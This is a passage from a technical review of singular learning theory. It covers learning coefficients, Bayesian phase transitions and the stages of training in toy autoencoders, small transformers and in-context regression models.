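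To test the prediction, the researchers drew samples from the posterior with the No-U-Turn sampler, a standard Markov chain method. At each sample size they generated ten datasets and ran six chains on each, which gave 3,000 posterior samples per dataset. They sorted the samples by the number of corners in the outline of the six arrows and by the number of positive biases. Pentagons were the most common type at 500 examples, and hexagons became the most common between 600 and 700.

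This sorting rule could have produced a false match, since six arrows can have a five-cornered outline without being close to the regular pentagon. Chen and colleagues therefore projected the samples onto a plane, ignoring rotations and relabelling of features, and inspected members of each cluster. The samples were close to known critical points when there were more than 400 examples. With fewer, the posterior was more spread out and other kinds of square appeared, so they advise against reading much into the agreement there.

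The agreement at 600 to 700 is about as good as ten datasets allow. The difference in squared error between pentagon and hexagon has a standard deviation of about 0.17 across examples, mostly because the pentagon has a very large error on the feature it doesn't represent. Over 600 examples, this variation moves the crossing by more than 200 in either direction for a single dataset, and by about 70 for the average over ten. The value of 601 is well within that margin of 70, while 445 is below the observed range by about twice the margin, which is reasonable evidence that the prior term belongs in the calculation.

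Other constants remain uncalculated, including the curvature around each solution and the extent of the flat region around the pentagon. Each unit of log-odds they contribute would shift the crossing by about 55 examples. Counting the symmetric copies changes the prediction by only about ten examples, since the labelled features can form 144 distinct pentagons and 120 distinct hexagons.

The scaling of the likelihood is a more awkward problem. Chen and colleagues define the probability of the data with a factor of 1/2 in front of the squared error and say their sampler uses this definition, but the losses in their calculation omit the factor. Restoring it halves the loss gap and moves the predicted crossing to about 1,300, far outside the observed range. Most likely, the sampling code also omitted the 1/2. Otherwise the uncalculated constants would have to raise the hexagon's log-odds by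 about 6, and the match at 600 would be a coincidence.

Smaller versions of the network also supported the theory. With four features, the square reconstructs everything perfectly and the theory predicts no transition, and the sampled posterior stayed on the square at every sample size. With five features, the posterior moved from the square to the pentagon as the sample size grew. A square with a constant output for the fifth feature never held most of the posterior, as predicted, even though its loss is lower than the plain square's. The calculation is less exact for squares, because they lie where the loss is not analytic and several values of λ are possible.

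Sampling fails when there are many more examples. At 4,000 examples, the hexagon should hold almost all the posterior probability, but most chains began in the 5⁺ region and rarely left it. Only one of them reached the hexagon. The proportions depended on where the chains had started, so the comparison with theory is limited to sample sizes at which chains can move between solutions.

### Gradient descent on the same network

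The posterior changes as examples are added, whereas SGD changes the network's parameters over training time on a fixed dataset. Chen and colleagues trained the six-feature network on 1,000 examples to see whether the same polygons would appear. They started one set of runs at a square with a little random noise, so that training would pass through high-loss solutions early on. The loss showed long plateaus separated by sudden drops, and each plateau corresponded to a critical point in their catalogue.

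In the most prominently shown run, the network was first close to a square with one dead corner, whose bias is so negative that its output is always zero. In this state it reconstructed only three features and had a loss of 0.153. It then moved to a square with four working corners, at a loss of 0.104, and finally to the pentagon, at 0.069. The estimated learning coefficient rose at each drop in the loss. However, only about a quarter of the runs in one batch of 30 had any transition between critical points.

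A second set of 400 runs began at samples from the posterior for 100 examples, which gave more varied starting points. These runs also levelled off at losses in the catalogue, and critical points with lower loss had higher estimated λ. The estimates were poor for the most degenerate squares, where the fixed sampler settings returned negative values. Chen and colleagues rely only on the order of the estimates, which are higher for less degenerate solutions.

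SGD's final solutions did not match the posterior for the same amount of data. At 1,000 examples, the formula with the prior included makes the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon, and most posterior samples were hexagons. But Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from a pentagon to a hexagon. They suggest the move may be possible but very unlikely at any one step, for instance because a region of high loss separates the two.

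The network's equations show that when the pentagon's sixth arrow is short and its bias is well below zero, small changes to either don't affect any output for any example. The gradient for these three parameters (the arrow's two coordinates and its bias) is then exactly zero on every batch, so SGD can't move them. The same three parameters give the pentagon its lower learning coefficient. Their freedom gives the pentagon extra volume in the posterior, which more data can outweigh, but it can trap SGD at any sample size.

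### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues propose that whenever SGD moves from one critical point to another, there should be a sample size at which the posterior probability near the second point overtakes that near the first. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It doesn't require every Bayesian transition to occur in training, so the absence of a move from pentagon to hexagon in training doesn't contradict it.

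SGD transitions lower the loss, so the hypothesis mainly requires λ to rise. A single SGD transition in which the loss, λ and the constant term all fell would refute the hypothesis, because the formula would then favor the same solution at every sample size.

Chen and colleagues list eight SGD transitions in the six-feature network, and the learning coefficient λ rises in all of them. They also plot the free energies, including the prior's contribution, against sample size. The curves cross for six transitions, as the hypothesis requires. The other two, both between squares with several dead corners, are inconclusive because any crossing would come at such a small sample size that slight errors in λ or the constants could remove it. The order of the transitions also fits the hypothesis. Later steps in each sequence reduce the loss by less per unit of added λ, although two successive steps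 in the sequence leading to the pentagon are hard to tell apart on this measure.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the sampling experiment. Most of the eight transitions involve squares, so they depend on estimated coefficients and on a formula whose assumptions may not hold for squares. Also, nobody has observed most of the corresponding reversals in a sampled posterior.

The hypothesis is also weaker than its name suggests, because a reversal between two solutions counts even if a third holds nearly all the posterior. For example, training sometimes moves from the pentagon to 5⁺. According to the formula, 5⁺ overtakes the pentagon at about 1,600 examples, but by then the hexagon is more than 100 million times as probable as either. In such a case the hypothesis correctly predicts the direction in which SGD moves between two solutions, but a Bayesian learner would almost never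 choose either.

### Later experiments

Neubauer and Assis reproduced Chen and colleagues' results and then trained 4,000 autoencoders of the same size on data with varying sparsity, the chance that a feature is zero. Each feature was either 0 or 1, so a hexagon with arrows of length √2 and biases of −1 reconstructs the data perfectly when only one feature is active at a time. Half the networks started from this hexagon and half from a randomly perturbed square.

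The losses again clustered at particular levels, and solutions with lower loss generally had a higher estimated λ. Neubauer and Assis warn that comparisons are meaningful only within one level of sparsity. The best solution was a hexagon when the inputs were very sparse, a lopsided pentagon when they were somewhat denser, and a square when they were denser still.

Networks that started from a square seldom reached the hexagon, even when it was the best solution. Many had dead units, which Neubauer and Assis identify as the main reason for their higher average loss. Units that began with a small arrow and a large negative bias tended to stay dead throughout training, as expected from their zero gradient. Hexagons appeared more often in a few extra runs with a step size of 0.05, ten times the usual one. Whether SGD reaches the solution with the lowest free energy therefore depends partly on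 the step size, which isn't in the free-energy formula.

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) used 60 runs of the autoencoder to test whether free energy predicts when a transition happens during training. The results were inconclusive.

The largest extension of the theory is to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of correct answers. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) replace the loss with regret, the gap between a policy's expected reward and the best achievable. They use regret to define a posterior over policies and prove a version of the free-energy formula for it. As with the original formula, learning should go from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

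They tested this on an agent that learns to reach a piece of cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and equally likely to be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability wherever the cheese was. Later it still headed for the top-left region but passed through the cheese on the way where possible. In the last stage it went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated λ rose sharply, much as the autoencoder's loss and λ did under SGD. Based on the autoencoder experiments, Elliott and colleagues regard the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but they still describe its connection to the stages of SGD training as a conjecture.

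## Stages in the training of two small transformers

Chen and colleagues could list the solutions for their small autoencoder in advance and sample the posterior, but neither is feasible for a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the LLC throughout training, divided training into stages by the shape of the resulting curve, and then looked for what the network had learned in each stage. A first version of the paper appeared in 2024 as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*.

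The first transformer is a language model with about 3.4 million parameters. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at every position. The second has about 52,000 parameters and does regression. Its input is a sequence of eight pairs (x, y), where x is a list of four random numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. Each sequence has its own random weights, so the network can predict y well only by inferring the weights from earlier pairs. Learning from the input in this way, without changing the parameters, is called in-context learning. Both networks received new data at every training step.

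### Stage boundaries from the LLC curve

In a Bayesian phase transition, the posterior stays near one solution until another overtakes it. Hoogland and colleagues reasoned by analogy that training should pause briefly near successive solutions, and that the LLC should be roughly constant during each pause. They therefore placed stage boundaries at plateaus in the estimated LLC. To find these, they smoothed the noisy curve and computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They counted peaks and troughs as boundaries because the slope crosses zero there. A rising curve that levels off may never reach zero slope, so in that case they accepted a point where the curve was flattest and its slope was below a chosen tolerance.

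The rule gave five stages for each network. The loss in the table is the average on held-out data.

| Stage | Last step | Main change found | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | bigrams | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| LM2 | 6,500 | common n-grams | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| LM3 | 8,500 | previous-token heads | −0.18 | −1.6 |
| LM4 | 17,000 | induction heads | −0.40 | +8.6 |
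| LM5 | 50,000 | none found | −0.34 | +1.8 |
| LR1 | 1,000 | prediction without context | −0.32 | +21.4 |
| LR2 | 40,000 | in-context learning | −2.21 | +149 |
| LR3 | 126,000 | fragility on large inputs, collapsing weights | −0.07 | −12.3 |
| LR4 | 320,000 | further collapse of weights | −0.05 | −44.1 |
| LR5 | 500,000 | none found | −0.03 | +3.6 |

### The language model

In LM1 the network learns bigram statistics, which give the probability of the next token from the current token alone. Around step 900, its predictions came closest to the bigram frequencies of the training text. In LM2 it learns common n-grams of three or four tokens, such as the pieces of "honorable". This requires information about token order. Deleting the parameters that encode position had no noticeable effect during LM1 but began to raise the loss at the start of LM2.

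The next two stages build an induction circuit, which continues sequences that appeared earlier in the text. For example, this network splits the name Dursley into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". If the name has already appeared and "D" and "urs" come up again, the circuit predicts "ley". It uses two attention heads, components that gather information from selected earlier positions. A previous-token head in the first layer adds to each position a record of the token just before it. At the second "urs", an induction head in the second layer finds the earlier position whose record matches "urs", which is the first "ley", and raises the probability of that token. The method works for any repeated sequence, including names that never occurred in training.

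Hoogland and colleagues measured both kinds of head on random tokens, where memorized phrases don't help. Two first-layer heads attended increasingly to the previous token during LM3 and LM4. In LM4, two second-layer heads began to attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, and predictions late in a text improved relative to those near its beginning. The stage boundaries are approximate, since the heads that later formed the circuit had begun to read from one another's outputs near the start of LM2, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the network's predictions.

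Nobody seems to have identified the main change in LM5. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a later study that used the same five stages, still lists it as undetermined. The early progression from shorter to longer context also occurs in larger models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that their predictions first follow the frequencies of single tokens and then those of five-token sequences. That study did not use the LLC, so it supports the order in which the skills appear but does not test whether the LLC is a good way to find that order.

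### The regression model

The regression network first learned the best prediction that ignores the context, which is y = 0 because the random task weights average zero across sequences. Its outputs shrank almost to zero around the end of LR1. In LR2 it learned to infer the task weights from earlier pairs, which accounts for most of the total improvement in loss.

During LR3 and LR4 the loss on ordinary sequences still fell slightly, but the network got worse at sequences with unusually large x values. The decline affected inputs with more than about three times the training variance and was clearest between steps 75,000 and 130,000. The network kept improving on sequences with unusually large weights. Large inputs are so rare in training that they barely affect the loss. Because the LLC depends on the loss, it can fall while the network becomes less robust to them.

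Over the same two stages, many of the network's layer-normalization weights went to zero. Layer normalization rescales a network's activations to a standard size and then multiplies each one by a learned weight. If that weight is zero, the activation has no effect, and some parameters in the next layer no longer matter or matter only in combination. If each of those parameters previously had a quadratic effect on the loss, a fall of 44 in λ corresponds to about 88 of them. The collapse was strongest just before the output and spread to earlier layers during LR4. Training did not penalize large weights, which could otherwise have explained the collapse.

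Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse explains part of the fall in the LLC. They note that their argument strictly applies only if the weights reach exactly zero. They add that other changes may have contributed, such as some attention heads settling into fixed patterns that no longer depended on the input.

### Comparison with the free-energy formula

In seven of the ten stages the loss falls and the estimated LLC rises, which is the direction the formula predicts when solutions differ in loss. The timing doesn't match, however. In LM2 the ratio of added λ to reduced loss is about 18, so the formula's two leading terms give a critical sample size of about 80 sequences, but SGD had already processed 90,000 when that stage began. The order of the transitions also partly disagrees with the formula. The reduction in loss per unit of added λ should shrink from one transition to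 the next, but it is 0.05 in LM4 and 0.19 in LM5. The estimates are noisy late in training, so the mismatch in order may not mean much.

A calculation from the published figures suggests a more serious reservation about the rises. The LLC estimate is nβ times the average increase in loss when the sampler perturbs the network, and nβ was fixed at 66.7 for the regression model. The estimate rose by 149 in LR2, so perturbation added 2.23 more to the loss at the end of the stage than at the start. The network's own loss fell by 2.21 over the stage, so the perturbed networks had about the same average loss at the end as at the start. The same is true of LR1 and, with the language model's nβ of 21.7, of LM4.

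In these three stages, the estimate rose by almost exactly nβ times the fall in loss. That would happen if the perturbation destroyed whatever the network had just learned. The rises may therefore mostly repeat information already in the loss curve, and they support the theory less strongly than they would if the estimate and the loss were independent measurements.

The falls in the LLC can't be explained this way. In LR4 the average loss of the perturbed networks dropped by 0.71 while the network's own loss dropped by 0.05, so the network did become more tolerant of perturbation. But the Bayesian account also fits the stages where the LLC fell worst of all. In LM3, LR3 and LR4 the loss and the LLC both decreased, so if constant terms are ignored, a Bayesian learner would never have settled on the solution at the start of the stage.

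Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the collapse of weights could reflect the preference for degenerate solutions that the theory predicts at equal loss. But they call a full account of these stages an open problem, because the theory doesn't explain why training reached the more complex solution first.

These three stages may also be counterexamples to Chen and colleagues' Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. This is uncertain because Hoogland and colleagues did not measure the constant terms or show that the boundaries between the stages lie near critical points.

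### How firm the stages are

The stage boundaries depend on the checkpoint frequency, the amount of smoothing, whether time is measured in steps or log steps, and how flat the curve must be to count as a plateau. With these choices fixed, Hoogland and colleagues repeated each training run with five random seeds. The regression model went through all five stages every time, with little variation. The language model always showed LM1 to LM4, but in three runs LM5 split into further stages.

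The evidence for LM3 is weaker than this suggests. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, trained three more copies of the language model and report that some runs have no LM3. When they estimated the LLC on other kinds of text, the dip moved earlier or flattened out. They suspect that a small change in the sampler's temperature explains the discrepancy. That the estimate may be so sensitive to temperature is itself a reason for caution about a fall of only 1.6. The regression model's falls are far larger and appeared in every run.

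In the regression model, the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, which measure curvature, reveal only one of the four stage boundaries. This comparison favours the LLC, because the boundaries were defined using the LLC. A fairer standard is agreement with changes in behaviour and structure, and by that standard the gap is narrower. Wang and colleagues found that in the language model the Hessian trace identifies the ends of LM1 and LM3 but misses the end of LM2. It also keeps rising after LM4, when the LLC has nearly levelled off.

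This evidence is all correlational. Hoogland and colleagues call it suggestive and leave the causal question to future work. They changed "drives" to "and" between degeneracy and development in the paper's title before publication. They located the stages only after training had finished. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, classifies such work as explaining how capabilities develop and treats forecasting capabilities as a separate field.

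### The complexity of single attention heads

An LLC for the whole network can't show which part has changed. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated an LLC for each attention head by perturbing only that head's weights. They did this for all 16 heads of the same language model. They had already sorted the heads by behaviour into two previous-token heads, two induction heads, one head that attends to the current token, and eleven that mostly predict memorized sequences.

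Heads of the same type had similarly shaped LLC curves, and a clustering algorithm given only the curves reproduced the types. This is modest evidence, because each layer had only eight curves and the number of clusters was chosen by eye, although the clusters mostly carried over to the other training runs. In the second layer, the induction heads and a bracket-matching head finished with low LLCs, while the heads that had memorized the most sequences finished with high ones. Here the theory's sense of simplicity agrees with the ordinary one, since a short rule takes less information to specify than a long list.

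Wang and colleagues also used the method to make a successful prediction. The two induction heads had nearly equal final values on ordinary text, but one head's value was clearly higher when the loss was computed on computer code. They inferred that this head had specialized in patterns common in code. They then disabled each head by replacing its output with its average, and looked at which predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher value on code, these predictions more often involved repeated punctuation and special characters.

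The refined estimates also partly explain why complexity falls. A head's complexity can fall because it drops memorized sequences and comes to serve a narrower function. In every run, the values for the memorizing heads began to fall after LM2, even where the LLC of the whole network did not. At step 8,500, one first-layer head was helping to complete words such as "transformation". By the end of training, those words were no longer among its most important predictions, and it was supporting the second-layer head that matches nested brackets.

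Simpler measures capture some of the same information. The final ranking of the heads by refined LLC is close to their rankings by Hessian trace and by how much the loss rises when a head's output is swapped for its output on a different text.

### Larger language models

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) estimated the LLC of open language models in the Pythia family, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared it with how coarsely one can round a model's weights before its loss rises. The closest follow-up to the work on stages is *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, by Ji, Wang and Sun (2026). They studied Pythia-1B at all 154 saved checkpoints on a task that requires closing nested brackets. By disabling and altering parts of the network, and without using the LLC, they traced the skill to 26 of the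 model's 144 components. They then asked whether the geometry of the loss around each component changed along with its importance to the task.

With standard SGLD settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. The loss figures for the two small transformers point to the same problem. Settings tight enough to preserve the predictions returned little more than the prior. Ji and colleagues therefore used small perturbations confined to the region where predictions stay the same. The loss there was so close to quadratic that curvature almost completely determined the estimate. Higher-order terms added about 0.03% at a typical setting, so at this scale the estimate barely reflected the higher-order degeneracy that distinguishes the LLC from the Hessian.

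Inside that region, the nearest equivalent of the LLC is the number of directions that the data constrain. Between checkpoints, changes in this number correlated fairly well with changes in importance for components outside the bracket circuit (median rank correlation 0.47), but hardly at all for components inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that the circuit's components grew stronger along directions that were already constrained, which leaves the number unchanged.

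Unlike the local measures, the wide-ranging SGLD estimate correlated with how well the network represented the distance to the last unclosed bracket, with a coefficient of 0.46. Such an estimate may therefore be a useful indicator of development even when it is a poor estimate of the learning coefficient, but then the free-energy formula no longer explains why it works.

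## In-context regression, where a general method is learned and then dropped

The regression transformer in the previous section was trained on new random task weights in every sequence, so it had no tasks to memorize. If the weights come from a fixed list of M tasks, a network can lower its loss further by memorizing the list. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues studied this version in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). This setup is useful for testing the free-energy formula because the general solution and the competing memorizing solution both have known formulas. For intermediate M, the transformers first learned the general method and later dropped it.

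### Two ways to predict y

A task is a vector t of eight numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. Before training, the researchers fix M such vectors. Each training sequence uses one of them, chosen at random, and contains 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers and y is t·x plus noise of variance σ² = 0.125. At each position the network predicts y from x and the earlier pairs. The loss is the average squared error over the 16 predictions.

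Both solutions estimate t from the earlier pairs and then multiply the estimate by x. Ridge regression uses

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY,

where the rows of X are the earlier x's, Y lists the earlier y's and I is the identity matrix. This is ordinary least squares with a slight pull towards zero. It gives the best possible predictions when t can be any vector from the normal distribution, and it makes no use of the list of tasks.

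The discrete minimum mean squared error predictor, or dMMSE, uses

t̂ = Σₘ pₘtₘ, with pₘ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − tₘ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

This is a weighted average of the M memorized tasks, in which tasks that fit the earlier pairs badly get almost no weight.

Suppose tasks are single numbers, the list contains only 1 and −0.5, and the one earlier pair is x = 1, y = 0.8. Then dMMSE estimates t as 0.998 and ridge estimates it as 0.71. If the task comes from the list, dMMSE is almost right after a single pair. If it is a new task with t = 0.8, ridge gets closer to 0.8 as it sees more pairs, while dMMSE settles on 1.

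For any finite M, dMMSE has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution. Its advantage over ridge shrinks as M grows, because more tasks cover the task space more densely. At the first position, where there are no earlier pairs, ridge estimates zero and dMMSE estimates the average of the M tasks. This makes dMMSE's expected squared error lower than ridge's by about 8/M, which is 0.5 for 16 tasks and 0.0002 for 32,768.

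The free-energy formula covers memorizing tasks, though it doesn't cover memorizing training examples. The sequences here are always new, and a network that implements dMMSE is at a minimum of the population loss, so it has a learning coefficient.

### The passage through ridge

Raventós, Paul and colleagues introduced the comparison between these two predictors in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Their eight-layer transformers matched dMMSE when trained on few tasks and ridge when trained on many, even though dMMSE would have given a lower training loss. To find where the behaviour changes, they kept the number of tasks fixed and increased the number of training sequences. With up to about 16,000 tasks, more training moved the network away from ridge, and from about 33,000 it moved the network towards it. They call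 this boundary the task diversity threshold.

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal studied training below the threshold in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023). They report that networks trained on 128 to 2,048 tasks at first did as well on new tasks as on the training tasks, then got worse on new ones. They called this "forgetting" and found it across model sizes and learning rates.

Carroll and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters in separate runs, using lists of 1 to 32,768 tasks and, in one run, an unlimited supply. Every run started from the same weights and lasted 150,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences per step. They used Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each parameter, and did not penalize large weights.

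| Tasks M | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,860 | dMMSE |
| 16 | 2,570 | dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | dMMSE |
| 256 | 29,700 | in between |
| 512 | 34,400 | ridge |
| 4,096 | 150,000 | ridge |

Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended near dMMSE, and those trained on 362 or more ended near ridge. With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell towards ridge's level and then rose to dMMSE's. With 6 or 8 tasks, it dipped only partway. The threshold, between 128 and 362 tasks, is far lower than the one Raventós and colleagues found, but their networks were deeper and narrower and their data noisier, so the two aren't directly comparable.

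Carroll and colleagues also tracked how the networks' predictions changed during training by comparing their outputs on 512 sequences from the first task. Every network trained on this task because each longer task list contained all the shorter ones. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the outputs varied most. The second direction roughly separated dMMSE from ridge, and as M increased towards the threshold, the networks' paths to dMMSE bent further towards ridge. Random walks can produce similar bends in such plots, so Carroll and colleagues trust these bends only because the loss on new tasks changed direction at the same times.

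### Three regimes from loss and complexity

By the log-odds formula, the posterior puts more weight on ridge than on dMMSE when n ΔL + Δλ log n is positive. Here ΔL is dMMSE's loss minus ridge's, which is negative for any finite M, and Δλ is dMMSE's learning coefficient minus ridge's. The outcome depends on how ΔL and Δλ change with M.

When M is small, a network needs to store very little to implement dMMSE, so Carroll and colleagues expected its λ to be lower than ridge's. ΔL and Δλ are then both negative, and training should go straight to dMMSE. As M grows, dMMSE's λ should rise above ridge's, making Δλ positive. The posterior then puts more weight on ridge until n/log n reaches Δλ/|ΔL|. Since Δλ increases with M and |ΔL| shrinks, the switch to dMMSE should come later as M increases, and for very large M training should end before it happens.

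To check these assumptions, Carroll and colleagues computed the two predictors' losses and estimated the LLC of the trained networks. The loss gap shrank with M, as expected. The LLCs of the networks that ended near dMMSE rose with M and overtook those of the ridge networks at about the M where networks began passing through ridge. At low M, the memorizing solution is therefore simpler by the theory's measure, and the networks went to it directly. This is the study's best evidence for the theory, because a preference for general methods would not predict it.

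However, the LLC of the memorizing networks stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, even though each additional task gave them more to store. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may approximate dMMSE incompletely. The sampler's temperature could also be responsible, because at their setting of nβ = 30, the LLC estimate would barely reflect details of the stored tasks that change the loss by much less than 0.03.

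The value for ridge is also uncertain. Carroll and colleagues took it from networks at the end of training. By then the LLC had fallen in almost all the runs, in a late drop similar to the one in the earlier regression model. A network passing through ridge at step 3,000 had not yet undergone this drop, so its λ may have been higher. Estimates made during training give mixed support. For some of the shorter lists that showed the passage through ridge, the LLC rose sharply around when the network began to leave ridge. For longer lists the rise was weak or absent, possibly because the general fall in the LLC hid it.

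Carroll and colleagues identified which solution a network had learned by comparing its predictions with those of ridge regression and dMMSE, mostly on sequences from the training distribution. A network that closely matches one of them on those sequences may still compute its predictions differently, and may not match it on unusual inputs.

### The timing and the threshold

The explanation is qualitative, but a rough calculation can test the timing it predicts. Storing M tasks takes 8M numbers, which would add 4M to λ if the loss depends quadratically on each of them. The first of the 16 predictions alone gives dMMSE an advantage of 0.5/M in average loss. With Δλ = 4M and |ΔL| = 0.5/M, the predicted switch is at n/log n = 8M².

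With 128 tasks, this estimate puts the switch at 1.9 million sequences, which training passed near step 1,850, but the network began to leave ridge at about step 14,700. With 16 tasks, it puts the switch at step 20, before the network has learned much, but the observed step was 2,570. With 362 tasks, the switch should come about 11% of the way through training, but that network stayed at ridge to the end. By this estimate, a run of this length should produce memorization for lists of up to about 1,000 tasks.

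The estimate of Δλ is crude, and a better one could move these figures considerably. Including the other 15 predictions, or converting squared error into log-probability, would make the predicted switches even earlier. The formula therefore correctly predicts the order of the solutions and the direction in which M shifts the switch, but probably not when the switch happens.

The threshold is a more basic problem. For any finite M, the posterior should eventually move to dMMSE if the network can represent it, and Carroll and colleagues leave open why training doesn't. Insufficient training is one possible explanation, but when Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller model four times as long, for 2 million steps, the threshold did not move. Up to about 1,000 tasks, their networks came closest to ridge at a step that grew roughly as the square root of M. With more tasks, the networks kept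 approaching ridge for the whole run.

However, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that transformers on a simpler prediction problem kept moving slowly towards memorization even when trained on many tasks. This makes it harder to rule out a very late switch.

Limited capacity could also explain why a network stays with ridge, since a network that can't represent dMMSE well enough to beat ridge would not reduce its loss by switching. Raventós and colleagues found that making a small transformer wider or deeper raised the threshold. But in Carroll and colleagues' experiments, networks a quarter as wide had only a slightly lower threshold, and 362 tasks amount to just 2,896 numbers, so capacity is unlikely to be the main reason there.

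Carroll and colleagues also suggest that networks may lose the ability to change. The threshold is roughly the value of M at which the switch would happen during the late drop in the LLC. A collapse of weights like the one in the earlier regression model could make further learning difficult. The remaining possibility is that training doesn't follow the posterior in this respect.

### Explanations based on learning speed

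Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) first reported the loss of in-context learning, on a different task, in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained transformers on data where the models could either use the labels in the context or recall labels from training. The models first learned to use the context, then switched to recall while the training loss kept falling. The lower loss explains why recall eventually replaces use of the context, but not why the models learn to use the context at all.

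Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, attribute the order to learning speed. Their one-layer transformer has to predict an item's label, and the context includes another copy of the item with its label. The network can copy the label using attention or recall it using its feedforward part. Copying develops abruptly after a long delay that depends little on the number of items, while memorization takes longer the more items there are. Whichever develops first removes most of the error that would have trained the other. Near the threshold of about 10,000 items, runs that differed only in random seed ended with one strategy or the other, rarely a mixture.

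In this account, the general method appears because it is faster to learn, regardless of its learning coefficient. The account explains less well why copying later fades. Copying faded only if training penalized large attention weights more heavily than large feedforward weights. Carroll and colleagues used no such penalty, so this mechanism can't explain why their networks moved away from ridge regression.

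The most direct test of the speed explanation is in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026). Their two-layer transformer reads sequences generated by one of K fixed Markov chains, which are tables giving the probability of each of ten symbols based on the symbol before it. By removing connections one at a time, they found separate circuits for the two solutions. The general circuit relies on an induction head, as in the language model of the previous section. The memorizing circuit summarizes the sequence in a vector that identifies the chain, then retrieves that chain's stored probabilities. When they replaced this vector with one from another chain's sequence, the network predicted according to the other chain, which is much stronger evidence for the mechanism than matching outputs.

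With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorized them without forming the general circuit, while with more it formed the general circuit first. Gibson and colleagues then slowed the general circuit's learning by scaling down part of its gradient, which roughly doubled this threshold. Speeding up memorization by giving the network the chain's identity raised the threshold about tenfold.

The first of these interventions leaves the network, the data and the loss unchanged, so every λ and the posterior also stay the same. The outcome changes anyway, which means the posterior alone can't determine whether the general solution appears in this network. A Bayesian account could still describe which solution the network ends up with in the long run.

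Gibson and colleagues also found evidence of a second boundary. The general solution lasted longer as K increased, and the trend suggests that it would last indefinitely above about 7,000 chains. A separate estimate, based on the fraction of chains that the network memorized, gives about 5,000. In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, the limit depended mainly on the size of the identifying vector and the depth of the layers that decode it. If the network's capacity sets the limit, a permanent general solution is compatible with the free-energy formula, because no memorizing solution with lower loss is available above the limit. Both estimates are extrapolations, since no finite run can show that a solution lasts forever.

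### A Bayesian alternative to the learning coefficient

Wurgaft and colleagues also explain the passage through the general method by a tradeoff between loss and complexity, but they measure complexity differently. They write a program for each predictor, compress the code together with any data it stores, and use the compressed size K. After N training steps, their log-odds for memorization over the general method are

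γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK^β,

where ΔL is now the loss advantage of memorization, ΔK^β is the difference between the two values of K^β (times log 2), and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the network's outputs. They predict those outputs as an average of the two predictors weighted by the resulting probabilities. On linear regression, the predictions had an average R² of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match.

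The formula also implies that the time until memorization takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. In the simplest of the three settings, estimating the proportions of balls in an urn, this held for all but the last two data points. Wider networks memorized more readily, which appeared in the fit as a weaker penalty on complexity.

This is the most accurate account of the timing so far, and K can be computed before training, whereas the LLC requires a trained network. The accuracy comes partly from fitted constants that account for both the speed of learning and the strength of the preference for simplicity. The result therefore supports a tradeoff between loss and complexity, but not λ in particular as the measure of complexity. In the free-energy formula, the complexity term grows as log n, while here it stays fixed and the evidence from the data grows more slowly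 than N.

### Memorization as a continuation of the general method

The general method and memorization may share much of the network, although all these explanations treat them as separate competitors. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters from two labelled examples. The strategy that replaced in-context learning recalled a character's label from training, but it still depended on the context, since it worked only when that label appeared in one of the examples. Both strategies relied on the same second-layer attention heads, and the switch took place in the first layer. Putting the final second layer into earlier versions of the network hardly changed their behaviour, as long as those versions came from after the initial phase of training.

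They also found that the early, slow development of the later strategy helped the general strategy form. This may explain why a network would learn a method it later abandons. The general strategy persisted when the character the network had to label was an exact copy of one of the examples.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, go further and argue that ridge is an unfinished version of dMMSE. They study kernel regression, which fits a weighted sum of fixed features. When dMMSE is written as a polynomial in the numbers of the input sequence, the terms of degree three or less together approximate ridge, while the higher-degree terms depend on finer statistics of the task list. Kernel methods learn the low-degree terms first, so they come close to ridge on the way to dMMSE.

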